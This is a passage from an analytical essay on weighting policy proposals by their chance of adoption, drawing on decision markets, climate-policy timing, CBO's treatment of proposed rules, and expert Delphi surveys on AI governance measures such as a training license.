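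In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson accepts that this can happen, but only when the decision makers use information that the market lacks. In his example, a board knows exactly what a company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while traders know only the range. The prices then favor keeping an executive whom the board should dismiss. He built the example as a worst case, and argues from other versions of it that the problem is rare. He proposes letting insiders trade or having the market make the decision directly, and announcing exactly when the decision will come. If Congress were to vote on the license tomorrow and traders knew everything that legislators knew, prices in both markets would reflect the same 10 percent chance of an incident. The prices would be 19 and −50, and the difference would be the correct 69.

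Dynomight doubts that putting the market in charge is enough. Suppose people trade contracts on two coins, and whoever runs the market will flip only the coin with the higher price. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59 percent chance that it is always heads. A trader should want coin A flipped, but she will pay more for coin B. If others find out that B always lands tails, its price will fall and she will get her money back. If they find out that it always lands heads, she wins. According to Dynomight, whom Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traders bid B well above A when Bolton Bailey ran a real market on coins like these. The organizers revealed B's nature a day before the close, and by then the prices were right.

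Hanson concedes that the coin prices are badly biased, and attributes the bias to news that arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. When nobody knows when the decision will come, he would hold a new market before each possible decision time and include waiting as an option. He also suggests randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the changes that the market approves, so that some rejections convey no hidden information.

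*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias would survive even if the market made every decision and no outside information came in. Its example is a proposal for a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square, which would do slight harm. If traders believe that a country builds such things only in good times, they will pay more for contracts that pay out if the bull goes ahead, and the higher price will get it approved. A helpful bailout could be rejected because traders associate bailouts with bad times. In one of the essay's calculations, the market approves the bull whenever the chance of good times exceeds about 27 percent, even though the bull would do harm whatever that chance was. Rejecting or approving 5 percent of proposals at random would weaken the link between approval and good times by only 5 percent.

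An alternative is to settle bets only on the few decisions made at random and use the prices as advice for the rest. According to the essay, however, this makes manipulation cheap. If 1 percent of cases are random and officials otherwise choose the bidder with the higher market price 80 percent of the time, a contractor who bets to keep his own price higher wins the contract in 79 percent of cases, but his bets are settled in only half a percent.

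The essay's mathematics assumes that approval is correlated with good times rather than deriving this from how traders would behave, so it proves less than the title suggests about markets whose prices determine the decision. The real-world evidence is also thin. Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like particular car features, and the low and middling prices were far too optimistic. The essay suggests that traders may have taken a decision to test a feature as a sign of its merit, but Ford may also have cancelled some of those markets instead of settling them, and the essay calls this evidence circumstantial.

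The disagreement matters less than it seems for AI legislation, because Congress votes months or years after a market closes, when more news has come out. Hanson himself says that this order of events will bias the price. Dynomight would still use such markets, but would treat their prices as skeptically as any statistic that shows only a correlation. Forecasters who want the 69 can get it more directly by estimating the license's effect separately for a future with an incident and one without, then weighting the two estimates by the current probability of an incident.

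### Paying for speed

A measure's chance of adoption also depends on its content, so its designer may be able to give up some of its value to improve its odds. Climate economists have debated this trade-off for years. Goulder (2020) argues that most economic assessments of American climate policy wrongly assume that every option takes effect on the same date. This assumption favors the policy with the lowest estimated cost, even if it would take much longer to pass.

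He argues for hurrying because so little time was left. The central estimate in a 2018 report by the United Nations' climate panel was that the world could emit another 580 billion tons of carbon dioxide before warming probably reached 1.5 °C. At 42 billion tons a year, that would take 13.8 years from January 2018. It would take 10 years if temperatures respond more strongly to emissions, and 20 years if they respond less strongly. Fulfilling the pledges that governments made in Paris in 2015 would extend the 13.8 years to only 15.5.

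Suppose policy A would meet an emissions target more cheaply than policy B if both started together, but B could start much sooner. B may have the lower expected cost because it avoids some of the damage from waiting. Goulder makes this comparison without numbers, so the figures here are only illustrative. If A costs 100 and starts in six years, B costs 120 and starts in two, and each year of delay does 10 in damage, the total is 160 for A and 140 for B. A has the lower total only if each year of delay does less than 5 in damage.

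Concessions can be worthwhile for the same reason. Economists usually prefer a carbon tax whose revenue pays for cuts in other taxes, but Goulder thinks this package faces stiff resistance because few voters would notice the benefit. Sending every household an equal rebate would do less for the economy but may be easier to pass, as might tax credits for the industries that would lose most. Both concessions raise the policy's cost as economists normally measure it, but they lower its expected cost if they bring the policy forward by enough. To estimate this, he would ask politicians and political scientists how likely each version is to take effect by various dates, then use climate models to estimate the cost of the delay.

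The same test applies to the license in the table. Suppose exempting small developers would cut its value from 100 to 80. The exemption improves the probability-weighted value only if it raises the chance of adoption from 8 percent to more than 10 percent. If the law would pass anyway and the exemption would only make it pass sooner, its benefit is the harm prevented in the extra months.

Delaying AI policy may do more or less harm than delaying climate policy. Climate delay is harmful because carbon dioxide accumulates, much of its damage is permanent, and the dangerous level is close. Delay in AI policy would be even more harmful if an AI system caused an irreversible disaster. But a regulator that waits can also learn which safety tests work. Goulder allows for a similar benefit in climate policy, where delay gives engineers time to find cheaper ways to cut emissions, but he assumes that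 this offsets only part of the harm. Nobody has shown which effect is larger for AI.

Legislators seem to understand the value of concessions. In Zeckhauser's review, every bill that passed made some effort to soften its costs, and the bills that failed made less effort on average. Some bills gave the losers research grants or compensation, and others phased in their requirements. Another method was to make a requirement depend on its actual cost. In his example, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) thinks a new standard would cost a factory $1 million, while the company expects $5 million. Both can accept a rule that relaxes the standard if the cost reaches $3 million, because each expects to be proved right. A licensing bill could similarly reassure developers who fear long delays, by promising a decision within a fixed number of weeks. Such terms only work if both sides trust whoever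 measures the result. Ten bills are too few to show that concessions caused the successes, and bills that were already easy to pass may attract compromise.

A modest law can also improve the odds of a later one. *Accounting for political feasibility in climate instrument choice* (2014) argues that incremental measures can give policymakers more time and make other measures easier to adopt, and that analysts miss these benefits when they compare only how policies would perform once adopted. The formula for the value of support includes a separate term for the later measure. If passing the disclosure law would raise the license's chance of eventual adoption by 3 percentage points, that effect alone adds 3 points to the disclosure law's 15.

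### Half a license

Concessions also change which law the legislature passes. A committee may remove the inspectors or the tests from a licensing bill, and half of a good law may not do half the good. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's theory of the second best, published in 1956, explains why. They considered an economy in which several conditions must all hold for the best possible outcome. They proved that if one condition cannot hold, it is generally no longer best to satisfy the others, and satisfying more of them can make things worse.

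The standard example is a monopoly that pollutes. Ideally a government would break up the monopoly and tax the pollution. If the tax is politically impossible, breaking up the monopoly may do harm, because competing firms would charge lower prices, produce more and so pollute more.

Suppose a licensing bill shields licensed developers from lawsuits in return for passing strict safety tests, and the two provisions together are worth 100. If legislators remove the tests but keep the shield, the bill is worth −15, because developers lose a reason to be careful and nothing replaces it. If Congress kept the Sanders-Casar bill's pause but dropped the new department whose rules are supposed to end it, the pause could last indefinitely.

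An analyst can deal with this by treating each version that might pass as a separate outcome:

V = Σ (chance of version k × value of version k)

If the full license is worth 100 and has an 8 percent chance of passing, and the stripped version is worth −15 and has a 20 percent chance, the bill's expected value is 8 − 3, or 5. A campaign that raised the first chance by 1 percentage point and the second by 8 would lower that value by 0.2, even though it promoted a good law and made some form of licensing bill much more likely to pass.

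The theorem means that we can't value part of a bill by rating the full bill and giving each part a share of the score. It doesn't imply that partial measures are usually bad; a license without its whistleblower protections might still be worth 90. Additions that would otherwise be wasteful can also become worthwhile. For example, if politics keeps a carbon price low, a clean energy subsidy may be worth having, even though it would add little to a full carbon price.

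### Does weighting reward timidity?

Some readers will suspect that multiplying a proposal's chance of adoption by its value favors small ideas. The license does score lower in the table, and a field that rated every proposal this way might spend its time on bills that would pass anyway.

The formula does not inherently favor modest measures. The license in the table is worth 6.7 times as much as the disclosure law, but the disclosure law is 7.5 times as likely to pass, so its expected value is slightly higher. If the license's chance were 10 percent instead of 8, the license would come out ahead by 10 to 9. Hardly anyone can tell an 8 percent chance from a 10 percent chance for a new kind of law, so it would be foolish to reject the license over this difference. An honest analyst would report only that the two measures tie if the license has a 9 percent chance of passing.

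Timidity is more likely to come from how people use the formula. They may round a small chance down to zero. But Zeckhauser found that the fate of his bills was unclear until the final votes, and he thought it too simple to call a measure feasible or infeasible, as if its chance had to be 1 or 0. A sponsor may also weaken her proposal repeatedly to improve its chances. She might cut the license's value to 80 points for a 10.5 percent chance of adoption, then to 60 points for 15 percent, then to 40 points for 23 percent. The weighted value rises each time, from 8 to 8.4, 9 and 9.2, but she has given up more than half of the law's value for gains well within the error of her guesses.

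The more serious objection is that a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Suppose several large funders will back the license only if they think it has at least a 15 percent chance of adoption. Its chance is 20 percent with their money and 8 percent without it. If a respected forecaster publishes 8 percent, the funders stay away and her forecast is accurate. If she publishes 20 percent, they back the license and that forecast is accurate too. Her record of past accuracy doesn't help her choose which to publish, because either would be right.

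The expectation that a strip mining law would pass may have helped it pass. Zeckhauser reports that by the fourth attempt the industry had accepted the law as inevitable, which presumably weakened its resistance. But the new administration also favored the bill, and the bill's sponsors had ended the copper industry's opposition by limiting it to coal, so it is hard to say how much the expectation contributed.

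The forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing both probabilities of adoption, 8 percent if the funders stay out and 20 percent if they join. The funders can then see that joining together would add 12 percentage points to the chance of a law worth 100 points, and decide whether the expected gain of 12 points justifies the money. They could not see this from the 8 percent figure alone, which is based on the assumption that they have already decided to stay out.

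## How government analysts treat measures that may not take effect

Government analysts have more reason than most forecasters to worry that their predictions will help bring about the outcomes they predict, because the people who read their estimates often decide what becomes law. They mostly avoid this problem by fixing in advance which uncertain measures to count and how much weight to give them. The clearest example is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that estimates the cost of bills for the United States Congress.

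### The bill before Congress

CBO must estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee of either chamber approves. It compares federal spending and revenue under the bill with CBO's baseline, a ten-year projection of the budget under existing law. CBO takes each bill as written and doesn't predict how Congress might amend it. If a committee approved the Sanders-Casar bill, the bill's low chance of becoming law would not lower CBO's cost estimate.

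CBO sees no plausible alternative, because estimates that included its own predictions about Congress would be hard to interpret. Suppose a bill would cost $100 billion and has an 8 percent chance of passing. A probability-weighted estimate would be $8 billion, but the government would spend either $100 billion or nothing. Legislators deciding whether to enact the bill need to know what it would cost if enacted. A weighted estimate would also rise as the bill became more likely to pass, even if its provisions stayed the same.

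CBO still has to predict what a bill would do once enacted, and it says its estimates generally aim for the middle of the likely budgetary outcomes (CBO 2025). One bill would have ordered a study of the condition of every public school in the country but did not specify a method. After consulting experts, CBO assumed that the Department of Education would combine existing data with inspections at a sample of schools, which is cheaper than visiting them all. For a bill to reimburse communities after spills of hazardous materials, CBO expected about 80 incidents a year at an average of $230,000 each, or roughly $18 million a year.

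For an AI licensing bill, CBO would likewise have to guess how many inspectors the new agency would hire and how many developers would apply. It would estimate only the bill's effect on the budget, so someone else would have to value the harm that licensing prevented.

### The rules around the bill

Regulations are harder to classify because an agency usually publishes a proposed rule and takes comments before deciding whether to finalize, change or drop it. Congress doesn't vote on the proposed rule, but the rule can alter what a bill on the same subject would add, so CBO needs some way to account for it in the baseline.

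In a letter to the chairman of the House Budget Committee, CBO (2007) explained that it counts an administrative action in full if the action is clearly going to happen and leaves it out if it looks unlikely. When the situation is quite uncertain, CBO typically counts half the effect, and in rare cases less. Counting half is the same as assuming that the action will certainly happen but have half its full effect, or that it has an even chance of happening in full and otherwise has no effect.

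| Measure | Share of its effect that CBO counts |
|---|---|
| The bill whose cost it is estimating | All |
| Other bills that Congress has not passed | None |
| A proposed regulation | Usually half |
| A final regulation | All |

The weight depends little on the obstacles a proposal faces. A CBO fact sheet from 2008 lists three proposed Medicaid rules, on rehabilitation services, medical education and outpatient clinics. Congress had temporarily blocked the first two but not the third, and CBO gave all three a weight of 50 percent.

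### Dividing up the uninsured

In March 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed a rule that would shorten the enrollment period for the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces and require more proof of eligibility for subsidies. CBO's *Estimated Effects on the Number of Uninsured People in 2034* (2025) put the rule's full effect at 1.8 million more people without insurance in 2034. Because the rule was still a proposal, CBO included half of that increase, 900,000 people, in its baseline.

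The House then passed H.R. 1, a large budget bill that would, among other things, write most of the rule into law. CBO credited the other 900,000 to the bill. Write E for the full effect of a rule and w for the share already in the baseline. The two simplest kinds of bill then have these effects:

bill that writes the rule into law = (1 − w) × E

bill that blocks the rule = −w × E

The choice of w changes the bill's estimated effect. CBO estimated that H.R. 1 as a whole would add 10.9 million uninsured people. If we ignore interactions between provisions, leaving the proposed rule out of the baseline would have raised this to about 11.8 million, and counting it in full would have lowered it to about 10 million. The total number of people who would end up uninsured is the same in each case.

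These two figures are easy to confuse. In May, Axios' *4.2M more uninsured if ACA subsidies expire* (2025) reported a preliminary CBO estimate that codifying the rule would leave 1.8 million more people uninsured. CBO's June estimate for that part of the bill was 900,000. The estimates differ because the first was the full effect of the policy, while the second was what the bill would add to a baseline that already included half of that effect.

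The department made the rule final in June 2025. CBO usually counts a final rule in full, so it would have estimated no effect for a bill that only repeated the rule. But CBO had measured H.R. 1 against a baseline that reflected administrative actions only up to April 10. In August, after the bill had become law, CBO's *Clarifications of Marketplace Coverage and Eligibility Under Public Law 119-21* (2025) still used half the effect of the March proposal. A fixed cutoff makes successive versions of a bill easier to compare, but by then the baseline reflected a proposal that the final rule had replaced.

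Counting the final rule in full for every year would also have been wrong, because, as KFF's *CMS Marketplace Rule's Sunset Provisions Could Help Congress Find Budget Reconciliation Savings* (2025) pointed out, several of its provisions would expire after a year. One was an income check that applies only in 2026. If a law made such a provision permanent, analysts should credit the law with all of the provision's effect in 2034, not half. CBO's weight is meant to account for uncertainty about what a final rule will contain as well as whether there will be one, but a single figure couldn't reflect that some provisions would last and others would not.

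The timing of a rule can also create budget savings on paper. KFF's *Implications of Congress Eliminating Major Biden Era Regulations for Medicaid* explains that CBO treats final rules as part of current law, so repealing them can count toward a bill's savings. This gives a party that wants savings from a repeal a reason to wait until the rule is final, and a party that wants savings from a regulation a reason to put it in a bill before the agency finishes it.

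### The cars that would be half electric

The weight given to a proposed rule can greatly affect budget projections, as it did with the Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 proposal on vehicle emissions. Stricter standards would push manufacturers toward electric cars, whose buyers could claim tax credits and would stop paying gasoline tax. In *The Budget and Economic Outlook* of February 2024, CBO gave the proposal a weight of 50 percent. Largely as a result, it added $224 billion to projected deficits over ten years for vehicle credits and lost gasoline tax, though that sum also reflected looser Treasury guidance on the credits and new data on vehicle sales.

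The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a group that argues for lower deficits, used CBO's projections to estimate the emissions rule's full cost. CRFB's *IRA Energy Provisions Cost Could Double With New Emissions Rule* found that CBO's projected cost of vehicle credits and lost gasoline tax revenue through 2031 had risen by over $100 billion more than earlier estimates could explain. It attributed most of this increase to CBO counting half the rule's cost, so it put the full cost at about $200 billion through 2031, or $280 billion through 2033. The estimate is rough because the Treasury guidance may explain some of the increase.

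The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget estimated that the energy provisions of the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act would cost about $1.1 trillion through 2033 with the rule and closer to $800 billion without it. The Congressional Budget Office's baseline was in between. Someone planning for either outcome would find the two separate figures more useful than the baseline, though the baseline may be a reasonable average.

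The rule did become final, and CBO's practice is then to count it in full. But in 2026 the government repealed the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, from Resources for the Future, estimates the costs and benefits of that repeal. In about three years, the right weight for the rule went from uncertain to one, then to zero. CBO's 50 percent weight accounts for the chance that an agency won't finish a rule, but once the rule is final, the baseline doesn't account for the chance that a later administration will undo it.

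### Why half?

CBO developed the 50 percent weight in consultation with the House and Senate budget committees. It justifies the figure on the grounds that the rulemaking process is uncertain, not on a count of how many proposed rules become final. To forecast more exactly, CBO would have to publish its opinion on whether the president's appointees will carry out their plans, and each side would have a reason to lobby for a different number. A standard weight lets CBO treat a Democratic administration's car rule and a Republican administration's insurance rule alike.

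Counting every proposed rule at 50 percent creates a systematic error if the true chance of taking effect is far from half. Suppose agencies propose ten rules that would each cost $10 billion, and eight take full effect while two are dropped. The total is $80 billion, but the flat 50 percent estimate is $50 billion. Adding more rules would not make the error average out. Analysts would also credit each bill that codifies one of these rules with $5 billion, when on average it would add only $2 billion. If five of the ten rules took effect, the total would be right, but the estimate for each rule would still be wrong.

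The flat weight also leaves CBO to judge whether an action is unlikely enough to count as 0 percent or clear enough to count as 100 percent. Moving an action from 0 to 50 percent may matter more than choosing between 50 and 60 percent.

Members of Congress have mostly asked for more disclosure about such measures rather than a change in how they are weighted. In June 2024, the House Budget Committee (2024) complained that CBO included executive actions in its baseline without accounting for them separately. Representative Ron Estes introduced a bill in December 2025 that would respond to that complaint (WTFVote, *To include certain executive and judicial actions in the baseline calculation*, 2025). According to Congress Docket's summary under the same title, the bill would require CBO to include these actions, using practices agreed with the budget committees, and to list separately, where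 practicable, every new action with a budgetary effect of at least $50 billion over roughly a decade.

For that list, CBO would treat proposed actions as final and count their full cost. A proposal with a full cost of $80 billion would then be included, whereas it falls below the limit if CBO counts only half. The baseline could keep counting 50 percent, as a neutral assumption, and readers would see the full amount beside it.

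Representative Ben Cline's *Cost Estimate Clarity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, April 2026) deals with a different part of the baseline. Budget law tells CBO to assume that some programs continue, which can make extending them look free. The bill would have CBO state how much such assumptions change each estimate, but would not change the 50 percent weight. CRFB's *The Better Budget Process Initiative* lists the more thorough reform of keeping one baseline for enforcing budget rules and another for projecting the budget. The enforcement baseline could then use a simple convention, while the projection could use CBO's best guess about each regulation.

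### Screening options in Brussels

The European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, has to choose among designs before there is a bill. Its *Better Regulation Toolbox*, a manual for officials, tells them to collect a wide range of options and discard the weakest before assessing the rest in detail. The Commission prepared the AI Act under the 2017 edition, which it replaced in November 2021. Under the 2017 edition, an option should respect the EU treaties and fundamental rights, and officials should be able to implement, monitor and enforce it. Officials also consider matters such as proportionality and consistency with existing policy. They may drop an option that would clearly fail to win the political support it needs for adoption or implementation.

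The word "clearly" means the political test should exclude only options with almost no chance of adoption. An option with a one-in-three chance should pass, and the detailed comparison would then not count its odds against it. This avoids false precision, but an option that narrowly fails the test gets no assessment. If officials drop a training license because governments would refuse it, nobody finds out how much good it would have done. A change of government could later make the license possible, and no analysis would be ready.

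The Commission's April 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act compared five options with a baseline of no new EU law on AI. The options were a voluntary label, separate laws for particular sectors, binding rules for high-risk systems, the same rules plus voluntary codes of conduct for other systems, and binding rules for all AI. The Commission preferred the fourth. It assessed binding rules for all AI and rejected them because they would burden many harmless systems, not because of how legislators might vote.

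The European Commission estimated that complying with its preferred option for the AI Act would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, and that checking compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500. It did not multiply these costs by the chance that the European Parliament and the member states would agree to the law. None of the five options it assessed was a compute threshold, which legislators later added to the Act, so the assessment was of little help in judging a provision that turned out to matter a great deal for frontier developers.

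### Climate options without a probability

In its 2018 report, the source of Goulder's carbon budget, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assessed the feasibility of many ways to cut emissions or adapt to warming. It considered six dimensions of feasibility: geophysical, environmental, technological, economic, socio-cultural and institutional. Each has several indicators. The institutional ones include political acceptability, legal and administrative feasibility, and the capacity of the bodies that would do the work.

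For each dimension, the IPCC judged from published research whether barriers were absent, mixed or potentially blocking, and left a blank where there was too little research. It did not combine the six results into a probability, which would be hard to do sensibly because public support can't make up for a technology needing more land than exists. Governments can also use the separate ratings to see what they would have to change, since training more engineers will not overcome public opposition.

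But a funder can't put six ratings into an expected-value formula. Averaging within a dimension may also hide a serious obstacle. In the institutional rating, for example, good administrative capacity could offset political hostility, even though hostile legislators can block a measure by themselves. The IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions adds that most options face barriers when countries deploy them rapidly and on a large scale. A rating therefore needs to specify the scale and timing of the option, such as whether a training license would cover five developers or five hundred, and by what year.

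### What to assume about everything else

CBO and the Commission both assume that the measure they are assessing will be adopted. The IPCC does not assess a particular bill, but its 2022 report similarly keeps its estimate of how much each option could cut emissions separate from the barriers to using it. CBO also has a standard way to handle the uncertain measures surrounding a bill, which an analyst of AI proposals could copy.

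Suppose a federal agency has proposed a disclosure rule worth 15 points, the same as the disclosure law in the earlier example. Congress is considering a training license worth 100 points that would include everything the rule does. If the analyst counts half of the rule's effect in the baseline, the license adds 92.5 points. It adds 85 if the rule is certain to take effect and 100 if the rule is certain to fail. The analyst can use 50 percent without much worry, because the license adds far more than the rule at any weight.

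Suppose instead that Congress is considering a bill that only writes the disclosure rule into law. A 50 percent weight gives the bill 7.5 points, but the right figure could be anything from zero to 15. For example, if the rule has an 80 percent chance of taking effect without the bill, the bill adds 3 points. This bill's rating depends mostly on the convention, so the analyst should publish the whole range and say what she thinks the agency will do.

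## Expert panels that rate desirability and feasibility separately

CBO uses a flat 50 percent, so it doesn't have to form an opinion about any particular rule. An analyst who wants a figure for one proposal, such as the training license, usually has to ask people who know the field. Two research teams have asked experts on AI policy to rate how desirable a measure is separately from how feasible or probable it is. These ratings could in principle provide both numbers needed for probability-weighted evaluation, but they are hard to use, partly because people take "feasible" to mean different things.

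The two teams each ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds. Experts answer without knowing who else said what, usually see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own.

### An American panel that expects little from Congress

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from RAND, an American research institute. In January and February 2025, 24 US-based experts assessed 11 categories of measures that might give people a reason to prevent an AI catastrophe, such as a major cyberattack, a biological weapon or a loss of human control.

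The experts were not very optimistic about any of the categories, and were unsure whether most of them were desirable or feasible. The most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors were the least promising. The experts also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures in the next five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore suggest that decision makers concentrate on the more promising measures that don't need federal involvement. They also recommend well-designed disclosure programs and legal protection for researchers who look for dangerous flaws.

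A training license is mandatory and restricts who may train a model, so the experts would probably have rated it low too. But the analyst can't tell from this whether to lower her 9 out of 10. One expert may have marked down mandatory audits because auditors would miss dangerous behavior, and another because Congress would never require them. Only the first reason is relevant to the as-if-adopted rating. The advice to work around the federal government is based largely on the second, and is sensible for someone who needs results soon. A funder would still have to ask whether companies would adopt the voluntary standards without her money.

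It is also unclear how much the experts wanted the stricter measures. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), a short digest of the study, the experts rated nearly all the categories as desirable and doubted only that American politics would allow them. Romanosky and colleagues describe most of the categories as uncertain in both desirability and political feasibility, and their account deserves more weight because they ran the study. Average effectiveness, according to the digest, was 3.3 for measures aimed at AI developers, 3.0 for well-meaning users and 2.3 for malicious users. That order is plausible because people who intend harm have the least reason to obey a rule.

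By the last round, the experts had become more skeptical about the feasibility of most categories. They may have persuaded one another, or they may have been influenced by the news, since a new president took office during the survey period. Optimists may also have dropped out. Romanosky and colleagues report 24 participants and the ThinkTankWeekly digest reports 16, which would make sense if eight people left before the end, although the digest could be wrong. Suppose 12 of the 24 experts initially call audits feasible, and six of those 12 are among the eight who leave. Then six of the remaining 16 call audits feasible, and the share falls from 50 to 38 percent even if nobody changes their mind. To rule this out, researchers can compare the first and last answers of the people who completed every round.

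### A European panel that wants more than it expects

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used a variant called a Policy Delphi, which maps disagreements instead of trying to settle them. They invited 203 specialists in European AI policy. In April and May 2024, 22 of them completed the first round: eight academics, seven people from think tanks and other nongovernmental organizations, five officials from the European Commission and Parliament, and two people from industry. Each rated statements about the future on two five-point scales, one from very unlikely to very likely and the other from very undesirable to very desirable.

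| Statement | Desirable or very desirable | Likely or very likely |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties or international bodies provide robust global AI governance by the end of the decade | 86% | 28% |
| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models in the next few years | 48% | 9% |
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years | 0% | 81% |
| The EU's approach hinders innovation and drives companies and investors away | 5% | 19% |

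The 9 percent may be too low, because the published shares for that answer add up to only 96 percent. One more person may have chosen "very likely," which would raise the figure to 14 percent.

Ojanen and colleagues call this pattern a desirability-probability gap, because experts thought that some of the policies they most wanted were among the least likely to happen. The gap also appeared for new ways for citizens to take part in AI governance, such as citizen panels. One explanation they offer is that laws take years to write while the technology changes in months. Another is the idea of a race to build advanced AI, since politicians who believe in it may refuse to consider even a good policy if it seems to risk losing the race. Politicians can also lose votes over long-term reforms before the reforms bring any benefit.

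Only 19 percent of the panel expected European rules to drive companies away, and 46 percent thought this unlikely. But just two respondents were from industry, so the panel may have been less worried about this than companies would be.

The proposals in the first two rows of the table face different obstacles. Nearly all the experts wanted global governance, so its supporters mainly have to work out how to get governments to agree. The experts were more divided over severe restrictions on larger models, which 48 percent called desirable and 24 percent called undesirable, so a campaigner would have to persuade some of the experts as well as the legislators.

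A smaller gap between the desirability and likelihood ratings can go with a lower chance of adoption. For global governance, the gap was 58 points (86 minus 28). If all 22 experts had given it a 40 percent chance, none would have called it likely, and the gap would have been 86 points. If six had given it a 60 percent chance and the other 16 had given it 5 percent, the gap would have been about 58 points, but the average chance would have been only 20 percent. To calculate an expected value, a funder needs each expert's probability, which a rating of "unlikely" doesn't provide. The middle of the scale is even harder to interpret, because the 36 percent who chose it may have meant an even chance or that they had no idea.

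### What Europe should do and what America might do

In the second round, Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 19 experts, 12 of whom had also answered the first, and asked mostly about what the EU should do. Eighty percent disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry to regulate itself through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. The American experts, by contrast, considered voluntary safety standards one of their two best options.

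An expert can believe, without contradiction, that governments should impose binding rules and that voluntary standards are the best Americans can get for now. Ojanen and colleagues report that their panel preferred enforceable rules but considered voluntary measures more likely.

The European experts also rated factors that might keep the AI Act useful as technology changes. Enough money and staff for enforcement scored highest, with 84 percent rating it as important. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, scored lowest. Several experts complained that the Commission had enforced the EU's data protection law weakly. These responses are useful evidence for an evaluation that assumes a proposal has been adopted. They also suggest that the chance of adoption would be a poor summary of the panel's concerns.

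### When every measure is feasible

The results of another 2024 survey appear to contradict the American panel's view of audits. In that survey, 76 experts considered 27 measures for reducing risks from general-purpose AI, including bug bounties, staged releases and advance registration of large training runs. At least 91 percent thought each measure was technically feasible. Outside audits before a model's release were among the most popular measures, with 62 to 87 percent agreement. Early in 2025, the American panel put mandatory audits among the least promising options.

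The 76 experts were judging whether the measures were technically possible. Audits are feasible in that sense because a developer can hire an outside auditor now. Forcing every developer to hire one takes a law, and the American experts doubted that Congress would pass anything comprehensive. Reading the 91 percent as a forecast of legislation would therefore be far too optimistic, and the American result doesn't prove that audits don't work. The two groups may also have disagreed about audits because they were different people considering different lists.

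If all 27 measures count as feasible, the result doesn't help anyone choose among them. Lawford-Smith criticizes yes-or-no feasibility for this reason. A more useful question would be how good an audit could be by a certain date and at what cost.

### Thresholds without the politics

Researchers can also leave adoption out entirely. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts to respond to 98 statements about where to set thresholds for AI models and what should happen when a model crosses one. The team, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford, invited 379 experts. Of these, 166 took part in September and October 2024, most of them after reading definitions of the main terms.

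The experts disagreed about compute thresholds. Some liked them because training computation is easy to measure and outsiders can check it. Others thought developers could get around them, or that they would soon stop working. But they widely agreed that a compute threshold should not be the only way to judge whether a model's risk is unacceptable, because computation is an imperfect sign of danger. Most wanted different thresholds for different purposes, such as deciding which models need a closer look and which ones developers must not release.

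The survey can help drafters design the Sanders-Casar bill even if they don't know how likely it is to pass. After the bill's pause, officials would use the threshold mainly to decide which models to examine, so the experts' objection would matter little. During the pause, however, no one could train a covered model, so the threshold would largely determine what was forbidden, which is much closer to the use the experts warned against.

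The survey is weaker evidence that governments should have thresholds at all. Schuett and colleagues didn't ask whether thresholds were appropriate, and they admit that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Some participants raised doubts anyway. Experts can agree that a threshold should be enforceable by governments and still think that no government should adopt one.

### How far to trust the ratings

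Only 22 people answered, so each accounts for about 4.5 percentage points, and the 28 percent who expected robust global governance were six people. If the panel had been a random sample of European experts, the share of all such experts who expect it could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 48 percent, and the share who consider it desirable anywhere from 65 to 95 percent. These ranges don't overlap, so the gap is probably not due to chance. But the panel wasn't a random sample, because about nine in ten of those invited did not complete the first round. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that the shortage of people from industry may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation.

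They also departed from the usual Delphi procedure, in which experts see the first round's detailed results and are invited to revise their answers. They skipped this step partly because they were looking for a range of views and partly because new people joined in the second round. The figures in the table are therefore first reactions, which discussion might have changed, as perhaps it did in the American study.

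Vague wording is harder to correct for. The statement about severe restrictions doesn't specify who would impose them. Ojanen and colleagues interpret the answers as being about governments, but an expert could reasonably have counted a company that halted its own training for safety reasons. The statement also covers development and deployment, including of open-source models. An expert who favored licensing the largest training runs but wanted to protect open-source developers had no good way to answer. Likewise, an expert who expected a treaty by 2030, but not a "robust" one, would have to call the outcome unlikely.

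Ratings of political feasibility go out of date quickly. RAND published its results 13 months after the survey period ended, and within another six months the Sanders-Casar bill was before Congress. The experts were asked about adoption, so the bill's introduction doesn't prove them wrong, but anyone using their answers in late 2026 would want to survey them again. Judgments about a measure's value tend to last longer, though they can also go out of date if the technology changes. Ojanen and colleagues warn that rules on computing power could become obsolete if models need less of it.

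A desirability score may already include a discount for feasibility. In the European study, several experts praised citizen participation in their comments, and the panel had called new ways of organizing it desirable, but participation came last when the panel ranked its priorities. Ojanen and colleagues suspect that doubts about feasibility may have lowered its ranking. Suppose an expert thinks a license would be worth 100 points in force, but gives it 50 because she can't imagine Congress passing it. A funder who then multiplies the 50 by an 8 percent chance of adoption gets 4 points instead of 8, because the calculation counts the same obstacle twice.

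### A questionnaire for the license

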